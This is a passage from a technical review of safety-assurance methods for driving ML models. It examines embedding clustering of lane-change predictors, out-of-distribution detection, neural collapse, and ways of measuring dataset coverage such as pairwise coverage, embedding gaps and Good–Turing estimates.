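After training, De Candido runs the test windows through the network, stores their embeddings, and checks that a simple classifier can classify the windows from the embeddings alone. One classifier gives each test embedding the most common class among its five nearest neighbours in the training set. The GRU itself classifies 92.48% of the test windows correctly, compared with 92.79% for the nearest-neighbour method and 90.57% for a decision tree trained on the same embeddings.

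De Candido concludes that the embeddings are expressive enough to be worth studying. This is almost guaranteed, because the network's last layer also classifies using only the embedding. The nearest-neighbour result is more informative because it depends on distances. De Candido's three types of convolutional network, CNN-I, CNN-II and CNN-III, each have a "multi-channel" version that first processes the ten measurements separately. For these versions, the nearest-neighbour method scores four to five percentage points lower than the network, so being close to a training example is a poorer guide to the class in their embedding spaces. The scores are 87.51% against the network's 91.30% for CNN-I, 85.43% against 90.54% for CNN-II, and 85.96% against 89.78% for CNN-III.

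Next, De Candido groups the test embeddings with k-means, without using the labels, for every number of clusters from 2 to 21. The result depends on the random starting centres, so De Candido runs the algorithm 100 times for each number of clusters and keeps the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between embeddings and their cluster centres. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well each of these groupings matches the true classes.

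### What the adjusted Rand index counts

The ARI compares pairs of samples. A pair supports the clustering if its two members share both a class and a cluster. Let S be the number of such pairs, E the number that chance alone would produce with classes and clusters of the same sizes, and M the average of the number of pairs that share a class and the number that share a cluster. Then

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

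The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one, and it can be slightly negative. Suppose that k-means sorts ten windows, five from left changes and five from right changes, into two clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left change | 4 | 1 |
| Right change | 1 | 4 |

Each group of four contains 6 pairs, so S = 12. Each class of five contains 10 pairs, so 20 pairs share a class. Likewise, 20 pairs share a cluster, so M = 20. Ten windows form 45 pairs, so E = 20 × 20 / 45 ≈ 8.9. The ARI is (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) ≈ 0.28, although eight of the ten windows are in the cluster that matches their class.

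De Candido's dissertation loosely describes the ARI as the percentage of samples whose cluster label and class label are the same. Under that description, an ARI of 0.8 would mean 80% agreement. The formula that follows correctly compares pairs of samples, so the results are unaffected, but a reader of a safety case could easily misjudge them. For two large classes of equal size, with a share p of the samples in the matching cluster, the ARI is (2p − 1)², so an ARI of 0.8 corresponds to about 95% agreement.

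The index also gives every confusion the same weight. For example, k-means might sort seven large classes of equal size into seven clusters using two different embeddings. With the first, it spreads the L1 and R1 windows evenly over two clusters and gets everything else right, for an ARI of 0.83. With the second, it spreads K, L3 and R3 evenly over three clusters and gets everything else right, for an ARI of 0.67. The first embedding scores higher even though it can't distinguish a car about to move left from one about to move right. An engineer who reports an ARI should therefore print the full table of classes against clusters beside it, and state in advance which cells must be close to zero.

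### Similar accuracy, different clusters

De Candido's main finding is that networks of similar accuracy can produce embeddings that cluster very differently, as the LSTM and the multi-channel CNN-I showed. For most of the ten networks, the ARI peaks at around seven clusters, the true number of classes. At that point, the transformer scores nearly as high as the recurrent networks, and the fully connected network and the ordinary convolutional networks score a little lower. The low-scoring multi-channel networks don't peak at seven, although only the GRU is more accurate than the best of them.

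The low scores may mean that the classes are mixed together in the embedding space, or that they are well separated but have shapes that k-means handles badly. K-means forms compact, roundish groups, so it cuts a long thin class into pieces. Nearest-neighbour classification, which works with any shape, still classified 85 to 88% of the multi-channel embeddings correctly, which suggests that shape explains much of the problem. If so, the low ARI is a poor measure of the risk of confusing two manoeuvres. It does show that a safety mechanism based on distance to a cluster centre would work poorly with these networks.

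### What a UMAP plot can show

The last step of the procedure is to look at the embeddings. De Candido reduces them from 100 numbers to two with UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), an algorithm designed to keep each point near its original neighbours. On the plot for the ordinary CNN-I, the windows from the last four seconds before a lane change (L2, L1, R2 and R1) form separate, fairly compact patches that match four of the k-means clusters almost perfectly. L3 and R3 overlap with K, and k-means splits this mixed region into three clusters that don't follow the classes. De Candido attributes the overlap to drivers usually still being in the middle of the lane, and not yet moving sideways, five seconds before a lane change.

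This is useful because it shows which classes the network has difficulty separating and suggests why. But De Candido's definition of a meaningful embedding also requires L1 and R1 to be far apart. A UMAP plot can't establish that, because the gaps between patches do not reliably reflect distances in the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a review of how analysts use such plots, reports that they still commonly read the gaps as distances.

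The size of a patch is no more reliable. In *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026) sampled 500 points from each of two round Gaussian clouds, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. UMAP plotted the two clouds as patches of similar size and density. They set UMAP's minimum distance between plotted points to 0.5, as De Candido did, but used 50 neighbours where De Candido used 15. The original points had only two coordinates, so the distortion didn't come from reducing the number of dimensions.

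Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that for any dataset with clear clusters, there is an "impostor" dataset whose clusters are as weakly separated as one likes, and that t-SNE, an older method of the same family, can produce exactly the same plots from both. t-SNE converts squared distances into relative similarities, which stay the same when the same constant is added to every squared distance. A large enough constant makes all points almost equally far apart without changing the plot. They also prove that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside a cluster. This is the worse problem for a safety engineer, since the outliers may be the unfamiliar manoeuvres. The proofs do not cover UMAP, but the paper cites a 2026 theoretical result that any method with a fixed,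 small number of output dimensions must misrepresent the neighbourhoods of almost all datasets.

Biologists have argued over the same plots for years. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, found that two-dimensional plots distort data so much that they are counter-productive for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, replied that this conclusion relied on unsuitable measures of quality. They accept that the plots do not preserve distances, but show that the plots can still give useful information about neighbourhoods and classes.

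The defence covers part of De Candido's use of UMAP. An overlap between two patches is a good reason to look at those windows more closely. But any claim about distance or compactness needs a measurement in the original 100 dimensions, which takes little computation. Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score, among other measurements. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 for a sample deep inside a well-separated group and negative for a sample closer to another group than to its own. An engineer could use the true classes as the groups and inspect each L1 window with a negative score.

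### Training the network to form clusters

De Candido also tries to improve the clusters by changing the training. The idea comes from work on autoencoders, such as *Towards K-means-friendly Spaces* (2016), in which a network learns to compress unlabelled data into a form that k-means can sort. De Candido applies it to a classifier by adding a term to the cross-entropy loss:

L = L_ce + (α/2) Σₘ ‖feat(Xₘ) − hₘ‖²

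Here hₘ is the cluster centre assigned to training window m, and α sets the weight of the new term, which penalises embeddings that lie far from their centre. Training starts with seven random centres and a random assignment of windows to them. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, then has three steps:

1. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce L, with the centres and assignments held fixed.
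2. Assign each training window to the centre nearest to its embedding.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the embeddings assigned to it.

Only L_ce uses the class labels. The new term pulls each embedding towards the nearest centre, so it does not prevent K and L3 from sharing a centre. The term's value is also a poor measure of success, because a network can halve all its embeddings and double the weights of its last layer, which leaves its outputs unchanged but reduces the term to a quarter. The ARI avoids this problem because it does not depend on scale.

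With seven clusters, the training raised the ARI for every network except the GRU, whose ARI started high and fell slightly. The multi-channel networks went from clustering worst to clustering best. The training had mixed effects on accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy, standard training (%) | Accuracy, k-means-friendly training (%) | Epochs, standard | Epochs, k-means-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
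| Fully connected | 88.68 | 85.86 | 72 | 22 |
| CNN-I | 90.41 | 84.64 | 111 | 22 |
| CNN-II | 87.29 | 90.86 | 90 | 226 |
| CNN-III | 90.15 | 91.12 | 126 | 342 |
| CNN-I, multi-channel | 91.30 | 84.60 | 279 | 105 |
| CNN-II, multi-channel | 90.54 | 85.71 | 290 | 283 |
| CNN-III, multi-channel | 89.78 | 89.68 | 290 | 698 |
| LSTM | 91.29 | 91.05 | 130 | 241 |
| GRU | 92.48 | 88.96 | 152 | 97 |
| Transformer | 90.41 | 90.38 | 74 | 175 |

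The epoch counts help to explain the losses. De Candido stops training after 20 epochs without an improvement on held-out data. CNN-I and the fully connected network stopped after 22 epochs in all ten folds, so they stopped improving after about the second. De Candido takes such early stops as a sign that training was diverging, and warns that the method is sensitive to the starting parameters, the starting centres and the other training settings. Both networks already had the gentler setting, with α at 0.1 instead of 1. CNN-II, which gained 3.6 points, trained for two and a half times as long as before, and the extra training may account for some of the gain.

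*An Approach Towards Learning K-means-friendly Deep Latent Representation* (Roy, 2024) describes a likely source of trouble: classical k-means searches for cluster centres in a fixed space, but here the space changes during the search. Roy criticises methods that update both the embedding and the centres in every small batch of data, and proposes alternating between them. De Candido's algorithm already alternates once per epoch, but some of the networks still diverged.

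De Candido describes the lost accuracy as a trade-off for interpretability, and regains some of it by rejecting outputs that disagree with the nearest cluster. The table also gives a sceptical assessor reason to doubt that tidier clusters make a predictor more reliable. Two of the three networks that clustered best after the new training are among the three least accurate, and each lost about five points or more of accuracy while its clusters improved. Tidier clusters might still help on inputs unlike the test data, but nobody has measured such a benefit for the lane-change task.

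The UMAP plots add little to the case for the new training. De Candido notes that the R1 windows of CNN-I form a tighter patch than before the new training, when they looked almost like two groups. UMAP doesn't preserve spread, so the tighter patch may be an artefact of the plot. Even if it is real, it may not be an improvement, because the two groups could have been two kinds of right lane change, such as moving back in after overtaking and heading for an exit, which an engineer might have wanted to test separately.

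### Shared labels and shared manoeuvres

*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of slides from the car supplier Continental, requires that a method of gathering evidence should in theory measure what the argument needs, be known to work, and be correctly applied. The clustering check has a problem with the first requirement and possibly with the last.

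The ARI scores the clusters against the same seven class labels that cross-entropy training rewarded the network for separating. On new data, this is a fair test of whether the learning carried over, but accuracy tests that too. The ARI can't show whether the network distinguishes situations that matter for safety but have no label of their own, such as a driver abandoning a lane change or squeezing into a gap that is too small. An engineer could test this by labeling a few hundred test windows for such properties, which were not used in training, and checking whether windows that share a property are close together in the embedding.

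The labels also depend on hindsight, because a window counts as L3 based on what the driver did four seconds later. The driver may not have decided on the manoeuvre during the window, so some L3 windows may contain no sign of it. An embedding that places those windows among the K windows represents the evidence correctly, but the ARI counts the placement as an error. A network can therefore score higher by separating these windows in any way, including ways that work only on these recordings.

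De Candido's experiment may have a leak between training and test data, because the manoeuvres were cut into windows before the split and the paper does not say that windows from the same manoeuvre were kept together. If the 80/20 split was random and all three windows of a manoeuvre were in the pool, a given test window had a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) that at least one other window from its manoeuvre was in the training set.

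Siblings show the same driver, at nearly the same speed, among the same cars, so a network that memorised them could do well on the test set without learning to recognise lane changes. For lane keeping, siblings also have the same label. For a lane change, a sibling reveals the direction, which matters most for safety, but not the timing. This leak would raise the measured accuracy, the nearest-neighbour score and probably the ARI, and it could change the ranking of the networks by favouring those that memorise best. Schwalbe lists the separation of training and test data among the known safety concerns for neural networks.

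Keeping all the windows from each manoeuvre in the same set would remove the most obvious leak. But two cars driving side by side appear in each other's measurements, so assigning each whole recording to a single set is safer. Holding out one of the six highD sites would also test whether the clusters still hold on a different road. Until someone repeats the comparison with such a split, an assessor should treat De Candido's figures as upper estimates.

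### How tight clusters can absorb unfamiliar inputs

So far, all the test windows have belonged to one of the seven classes. A safety argument must also address where the embedding puts inputs that belong to none of them, and tight clusters can make such inputs harder to separate from those classes.

Networks trained for a long time as classifiers tend towards a state called neural collapse. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

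- The embeddings of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- The class means spread out as far as possible from one another, at equal distances.
- The weights of the last layer line up with the class means.
- The network in effect picks the class with the nearest mean.

K-means-friendly training pushes a network towards the first property. The second, equal spacing between class means, conflicts with De Candido's own idea of a meaningful embedding. In a fully collapsed network with seven classes, the directions from the overall centre to any two class means are about 100 degrees apart. L1 is then as far from R1 as from L2, and the natural order from "left change soon" to "right change soon" is lost. This embedding would get a perfect ARI, but it would no longer place similar situations closer together than dangerous opposites.

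Feature collapse is a different problem, in which a network gives unfamiliar inputs the same embeddings as familiar ones. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clouds of points in a plane. A network trained to tell the clouds apart mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clouds ended up on top of one of them. The discarded direction was useless for the task, so nothing in training led the network to preserve it.

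They also tested the effect on images by training two classifiers to recognise ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then checking whether the classifiers' uncertainty could pick out photographs of house numbers. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One classifier was 93.6% accurate on its own task but had an AUROC of 0.498. The other used the same method with a constraint that made the embedding roughly preserve distances between inputs, and it had an AUROC of 0.959 and an accuracy of 95.7%. It also used a different network design, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement.

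The constraint, called bi-Lipschitz, sets limits on how much the embedding may stretch or shrink distances. For any two inputs x and x′,

c₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖feat(x) − feat(x′)‖ ≤ c₂‖x − x′‖

with c₁ greater than zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps. A lane-change predictor could satisfy the lower limit only approximately. It condenses 500 numbers into 100, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same embedding.

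Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the difficulty is inherent in using a classifier's features. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks does not require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. In their view, a distance in feature space shows whether an input produces unusual features, not whether the input itself is unusual.

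The lane-change predictor could have the same weakness. Its training task favors features that capture sideways movement and the gaps between cars. A car drifting because its driver has fallen asleep may produce the same features as an ordinary left change and fall in the middle of the L1 cluster. A tighter cluster will make the drifting car look more familiar.

### Evidence on the trade-off

There is still a serious argument for tight clusters, because confining familiar inputs to a few small regions leaves more empty space in which an unfamiliar input can stand out. Harun and colleagues tested this with 100 classes of everyday images as the familiar inputs and eight other image collections as the unfamiliar ones. They built networks with two embeddings, training the earlier one to stay spread out and forcing the later one towards collapse. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar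 images and counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted.

| Network | Unfamiliar images accepted, ordinary training | Unfamiliar images accepted, two-embedding design |
|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | 97.4% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 83.2% |

With this improvement, accuracy on the original task fell by less than one percentage point. But even the best network accepted about two-thirds of the unfamiliar images, which is far too many for a safety mechanism to rely on. The link between collapse and detection is also imperfect, since detection improved in ViT-Tiny even though the classes were slightly less compact than with ordinary training.

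The collapsed embedding was much worse for learning new categories. When Harun and colleagues trained a small classifier on VGG17's embeddings to recognise the classes in the other collections, it misclassified 66% of the images with the collapsed embedding and 42% with the spread-out one. They conclude that one embedding cannot serve both purposes well.

Yang and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about detection. They studied networks trained on a single kind of data, such as satellite images or tissue slides, where every class shares the same sensor and style. Because these shared features don't help to tell the classes apart, training suppresses them. The embeddings then vary in only about as many directions as there are classes, so a change of sensor or setting, which would show up in other directions, barely affects them. Detection improved when Yang and colleagues used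 DINOv2 as a teacher to train a network to retain some of this variety. With the Mahalanobis distance and thresholds set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the rate of false alarms on familiar images fell from 25.6% to 13.9% when the unfamiliar images were of a different kind, and from 70.1% to 59.1% when they came from new classes of the same kind.

They also tried supervised contrastive learning, which explicitly pulls members of a class together, much as k-means-friendly training aims to do. With the Mahalanobis distance, the false-alarm rate rose to 32.0% for images of a different kind and 80.8% for new classes. A nearest-neighbour distance gave more false alarms for images of a different kind but fewer for new classes.

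The difference in training data may explain much of the disagreement. Harun and colleagues used a varied collection in which backgrounds, textures and styles help to distinguish the classes, so even a compact embedding has to retain some information about them. They also detected unfamiliar images from the network's output scores, whereas the Mahalanobis distance is computed from the embedding itself. The highD recordings were made with one type of sensor in one country in good weather and have only a handful of classes, so they are much closer to the case that Yang and colleagues describe. This suggests that tightening a lane-change predictor's clusters is more likely to hide unfamiliar traffic than to expose it. This conclusion extrapolates from images to motion data and needs to be tested.

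The same work offers a simple diagnostic, the effective rank of the embeddings, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary. It equals exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ), where λᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue of the embeddings' covariance matrix divided by the sum of all its eigenvalues. Yang and colleagues found that six of their eight networks had an effective rank between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes, which they classify as severe collapse. For the lane-change predictor, a value near 7 out of a possible 100 would be a warning, but De Candido does not report the effective rank.

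The choice of unfamiliar inputs can badly distort such tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark had included a class from the network's training data among its supposedly unfamiliar images. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to 0.911. The paper treats this as separate from the problem Li and colleagues describe, and supports their view that detectors trained only on familiar data fall short of what is possible.

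For the lane-change predictor, an engineer could leave one kind of manoeuvre out of the training data, such as lane changes during which the driver brakes hard, and check where the trained network places windows containing that manoeuvre. If they lie well outside the clusters, the embedding has retained what makes them unusual. If they lie inside, the engineer can train a linear classifier to distinguish them from familiar windows using the embeddings alone, as Li and colleagues did with images. If the classifier succeeds, the embedding contains the information and the distance measure is at fault. If it fails, a better distance measure is unlikely to help, and the engineer should try an earlier layer or a separate embedding before building a monitor on this one.

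## Measuring how much of the operating domain the data cover

An error rate measured on test data is no evidence about situations missing from that data, so a safety case needs a separate claim that the training and test data represent the ODD well enough.

According to de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, a framework proposed for the type approval of automated driving systems explicitly requires test scenarios to cover the ODD adequately. ISO 21448 also requires datasets that approximate the real world well, but Sahu and Carlan (2024) point out in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* that it gives no practical guidance on collecting them. The list of situations to collect also can't be completed. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) observe in *Did We Test All Scenarios for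 Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that a new type of scenario can always be found on real roads.

Engineers measure coverage in two ways. The first is to list the relevant conditions, such as weather and road surface, and count how many combinations of them appear in the data. This works only for conditions that someone has thought to name and label. The second is to compute an embedding for every sample and look for regions with few samples. This needs no such labels, but it reveals a gap only if the encoder maps the missing situations to a different region from the situations the data already cover.

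### Counting pairs of named conditions

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), road surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and curvature (straight or curvy). These have 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 full combinations, few enough to collect, but the number grows exponentially with the number of conditions. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) calculates that 20 conditions with three values each have 3,486,784,401 combinations. The same 20 conditions have only 1,710 pairs of values, since there are 190 ways to choose two conditions and nine pairs of values for each choice. Pairwise coverage, also called 2-projection coverage, is the share of these pairs that occur in at least one sample.

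Suppose a dataset contains two images, one of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curvy tarmac road in rain. An engineer then adds a third, of a curvy mud road under cloud.

| Conditions | Possible pairs | Filled by two images | Filled by three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and surface | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Weather and curvature | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Surface and curvature | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 21 | 6 (29%) | 9 (43%) |

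Nine well-chosen images would fill all 21 cells. A single image is enough to fill a cell, however, which Sahu and Carlan list as a limitation. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* deals with this by giving each cell c a required number of samples, w_c. If the dataset has n_c samples in the cell, then

coverage = Σ_c min(n_c, w_c) / Σ_c w_c

where the sums run over all the cells that can occur. Extra samples in a full cell don't raise the score, and engineers can require more samples for dangerous conditions. They also have to exclude impossible pairs, such as driving in the second lane of a one-lane road.

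Cheng and colleagues tried the method on a camera-based detector of cars ahead, using six scene conditions: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and whether there was an oncoming one. They started with five images. An optimisation program then picked the combination that would fill the largest number of empty cells, the CARLA driving simulator produced an image of it, and the process repeated. Six generated images completed the pairwise coverage. The resulting 11 images can contain at most 11 of the 72 possible combinations of all six conditions. A hazard that needs three conditions at once, such as a wet curve with an oncoming vehicle, may therefore be absent from a dataset with a pairwise score of 100%.

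A condition that nobody listed is a worse problem, because the coverage score leaves it out. Sahu and Carlan computed pairwise coverage for a network that marks out railway tracks in images from trains. The data contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the lack of fog in the data did not lower the score. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

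### Measuring gaps in the embedding

The simplest embedding measure is the nearest-neighbour radius. For a sample with embedding z, the radius r_k(z) is the distance from z to its k-th nearest neighbour in the dataset. A large radius means that similar samples are rare. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) sets k to 20. In video at 25 frames a second, a frame's 20 nearest neighbours may all come from the same second of driving, so the radius can be tiny even if the situation occurred only once. Engineers can avoid this by counting only neighbours from other recordings.

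Hashemi and colleagues also divide the embedding space into boxes and compute the share of boxes that contain at least one sample. This is practical only when the space has few dimensions. Splitting each dimension of a 100-dimensional embedding in two would create about 10³⁰ boxes, and nearly all of them would be empty for any dataset.

A density threshold compares a test set T with a reference set R, such as recordings of real traffic. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, propose estimating how densely the reference scenes fill each region, then checking whether every region above a certain density contains test scenes. One way to write this as a score is

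coverage = |{z ∈ R : p(z) > t and d(z, T) ≤ r}| / |{z ∈ R : p(z) > t}|

where p is the estimated density of the reference scenes, t is the threshold, and d(z, T) is the distance from z to the nearest test scene. The threshold keeps stray measurement errors from counting as gaps. It also discards rare situations, some of which may be the most dangerous ones.

Other measures assess how far the test inputs lie from the training data. To compute distance-based surprise coverage, engineers take each test input x and find the nearest training embedding of the class that the network assigns to x. Call this distance a. From that training embedding, they measure the distance b to the nearest one of any other class. The surprise of x is

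s(x) = a / b

The range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit U is split into m equal buckets, and coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. A high score therefore requires a mix of ordinary and surprising inputs. But a surprise value measures only how unfamiliar an input is, not in what way, so two quite different kinds of unfamiliar input can fall into the same bucket.

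Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose a simpler alternative. Let cᵢ be the mean embedding of the training samples of class i, and let zᵢ₁, zᵢ₂ and so on be the embeddings of the nᵢ test samples that truly belong to that class. Then

LSCDᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ‖zᵢⱼ − cᵢ‖

and the latent space class dispersion (LSCD) is the average of LSCDᵢ over all classes. Despite its purpose, this is not really a measure of coverage. Three test samples at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the class centre give an LSCDᵢ of 2. Three copies of one sample at a distance of 4 give an LSCDᵢ of 4, although they represent a single situation. A high value means that the test data are far from the class centres, on average, and an engineer still has to check whether they are spread out.

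### Does simulated traffic cover real traffic?

Developers who test in simulation need to know whether the simulator produces the traffic that cars meet on the road. Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator with 17,000 from Argoverse 2.0, a set of real recordings from six US cities. They turned each scene into a graph whose nodes are road users and whose edges record who is following whom, who is in a neighbouring lane, and who is coming the other way.

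They defined 18 patterns by hand, such as a platoon or a vehicle cutting in, and used an algorithm to search every scene graph for each one. The differences were large.

| Pattern | Share of Argoverse scenes | Share of CARLA scenes |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle following another | 31.8% | 42.3% |
| Opposite traffic at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Vehicle ahead leaving the lane at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |

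The last row amounts to about six CARLA scenes. A count that accepted one sample per pattern would mark it as covered.

Mühlenstädt and Bause also looked for gaps within a pattern. They divided each vehicle's speed into bins and flagged a bin if it held at least 0.5% of the Argoverse density and CARLA's density there was less than 15% of Argoverse's. In the pattern with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, CARLA had too few neighbouring vehicles at 12 to 15 metres per second. They report an overall node coverage of 62%, which appears to mean that 38% of the road users in the two datasets did not belong to any of the 18 patterns. Incomplete coverage is the usual weakness of named conditions, and it is why Mühlenstädt and Bause tried embeddings.

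For this, they trained a graph neural network on both datasets without labels. They made two slightly altered copies of each graph by adding noise to speeds and distances and removing some edges. The network learned to give the two copies similar embeddings and to give different graphs dissimilar ones. It represented each scene as a vector of 192 numbers. They looked at nearest neighbours and two-dimensional plots, and suggested the density threshold, but did not report a coverage score. They describe the gaps found with the patterns as a ground truth for judging the embedding, but don't report whether the embedding would have revealed those gaps. The comparison is good evidence that these CARLA scenes do not represent Argoverse traffic, but most of that evidence comes from the hand-made patterns.

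An advantage of the graphs over images is that they contain no textures or lighting that a network could use to tell simulated scenes from real ones. But the network might still separate CARLA scenes from Argoverse scenes for reasons other than traffic, such as tracking noise in the real recordings or different ways of dividing a road into lanes. The graphs also omit weather and light, so even a perfect score would not show whether the data cover rain or darkness. Since Argoverse is the reference, any situation missing from its recordings of six cities would not count as a gap in CARLA.

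### Estimating what is missing

A reference set is no help with situations that it lacks too. Statisticians have a way to estimate how common such situations are from the sample alone. Suppose an engineer samples 10,000 scenes independently from the traffic a car will meet and sorts them into clusters by their embeddings. Thirty of the clusters contain exactly one scene. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene will be of an unseen kind is

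f₁ / n = 30 / 10,000 = 0.3%

where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once and n is the sample size. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the reasoning as leaving out one sample at a time. If the engineer removes a scene and treats it as the next one to arrive, it is of a new kind only if it was alone in its cluster. This is true of 30 scenes out of 10,000.

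The estimate has a sampling error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n. For 10,000 scenes, that is a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the estimate. Errors that large arise when much of the traffic is still unseen. A common approximation for the standard error is √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds that occur exactly twice. If f₂ is 20, this comes to 0.08 percentage points, and the engineer could report a range of about 0.14% to 0.46%. Some assumption about the traffic is unavoidable because, as *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes, no estimator of the unseen share is reliable for every possible distribution.

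Driving data can easily violate the requirement for independent samples. Suppose the engineer adds the next video frame after each of the 10,000 scenes. Each new frame falls into the same cluster as the one before it, so no cluster has a single member, and the estimate drops from 0.3% to zero without any new information. The three windows that De Candido cut from each manoeuvre would distort the estimate in a similar way. Taking one scene per vehicle or per drive is safer. Even then, the result applies only to traffic like that in the sample. Good–Turing on the highD recordings could estimate the share of unseen situations on sunny German motorways, but not how much more is unseen in rain.

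The choice of clusters matters just as much. The estimate is 0% if k-means sorts the 10,000 scenes into seven large clusters, because no cluster contains only one scene, and 100% if every scene is its own cluster. By choosing the number of clusters, an engineer could get almost any answer in between. Engineers can instead fix a distance r and count the scenes that have no other scene within r. The share of such scenes is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a new scene will lie farther than r from all of 9,999 sampled scenes, provided that the samples are independent and the encoder was not trained on them. Engineers still have to justify r, for example by showing that the predictor's error rate hardly changes between scenes within r of each other.

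Published uses of Good–Turing in driving are hard to find. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply it to wearable motion sensors and hospital records. They estimate the total probability of states with fewer than τ samples, since one or two examples may not be enough for a model to work reliably. For the motion sensors, defining a state by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding sensor tilt raised the number to 44, and adding movement intensity raised it to 78, leaving fewer samples per state on average. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five samples. They got the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code.

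For these results, however, Pal and colleagues used each state's share of the sample as its probability. This gives unseen states a probability of zero, so the calculation omits the probability that Good–Turing estimates for them. In the driving example, suppose 20 clusters hold two scenes and 15 hold three. Kinds with fewer than three scenes then make up (30 + 2 × 20)/10,000 = 0.7% of traffic by sample share, but (30 + 2 × 20 + 3 × 15)/10,000 = 1.15% by the Good–Turing estimate.

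Pal and colleagues also show how a coverage figure limits a claim about accuracy. If B is the share of traffic that lacks enough data, the overall error rate is

e = (1 − B) · e_supported + B · e_blind

In the worst case, where the component is wrong in every unseen situation, a B of 0.3% adds almost 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. This limit is useful for comparing two datasets but far too loose to support a claim about crashes, which a safety case may have to bound at less than one in a million frames.

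### Filling a gap with generated images

Once engineers know what data are missing, they can collect them or, for camera images, try to generate them. Hashemi and colleagues tested generated images on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They compared two object detectors on a deliberately unbalanced test set of 1,000 daytime and 100 night-time images. Both detectors had been trained on 5,000 daytime images, and one also on 5,000 night-time images.

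Their method has three steps:

1. A vision-language model, which matches images to short descriptions, labels each image as day or night, clear or rainy, and so on. It found the night images with 98% precision and recall. A k-means clustering of the embeddings then shows which conditions the encoder registers. Of the images labelled as night, 81% fell into a single cluster, against 50% for the next condition, rain.
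2. An image generator turns the daytime images into night-time versions of the same scenes.
3. Embedding measures check whether the new images resemble real night images and fill the space around them.

On the original test set, the day-only detector scored slightly higher than the detector trained on day and night, at 0.467 against 0.462. (The score, mAP@50, runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false detections.) With the generated night images added, the detector trained on day and night scored higher, at 0.417 against 0.403. Real night images gave the same ranking, at 0.443 against 0.427. The generated images therefore corrected the choice of detector, but both scores were about 0.025 lower than with real night images.

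Hashemi and colleagues then repeated the test with an unsuitable generator that they had trained on wildlife-camera images. Those cameras record night scenes in grey infrared, so the generator's images looked quite unlike a street at night. In the table, drift measures how far a set of images lies from real night images in the embedding. The radius is the nearest-neighbour radius for night images after that set is added to them.

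| Images | Drift | Radius | Day-only detector | Day-and-night detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 0.514 | 0.334 | 0.526 | 0.517 |
| Generated night, driving generator | 0.122 | 0.255 | 0.372 | 0.411 |
| Generated night, wildlife generator | 0.949 | 0.298 | 0.366 | 0.409 |
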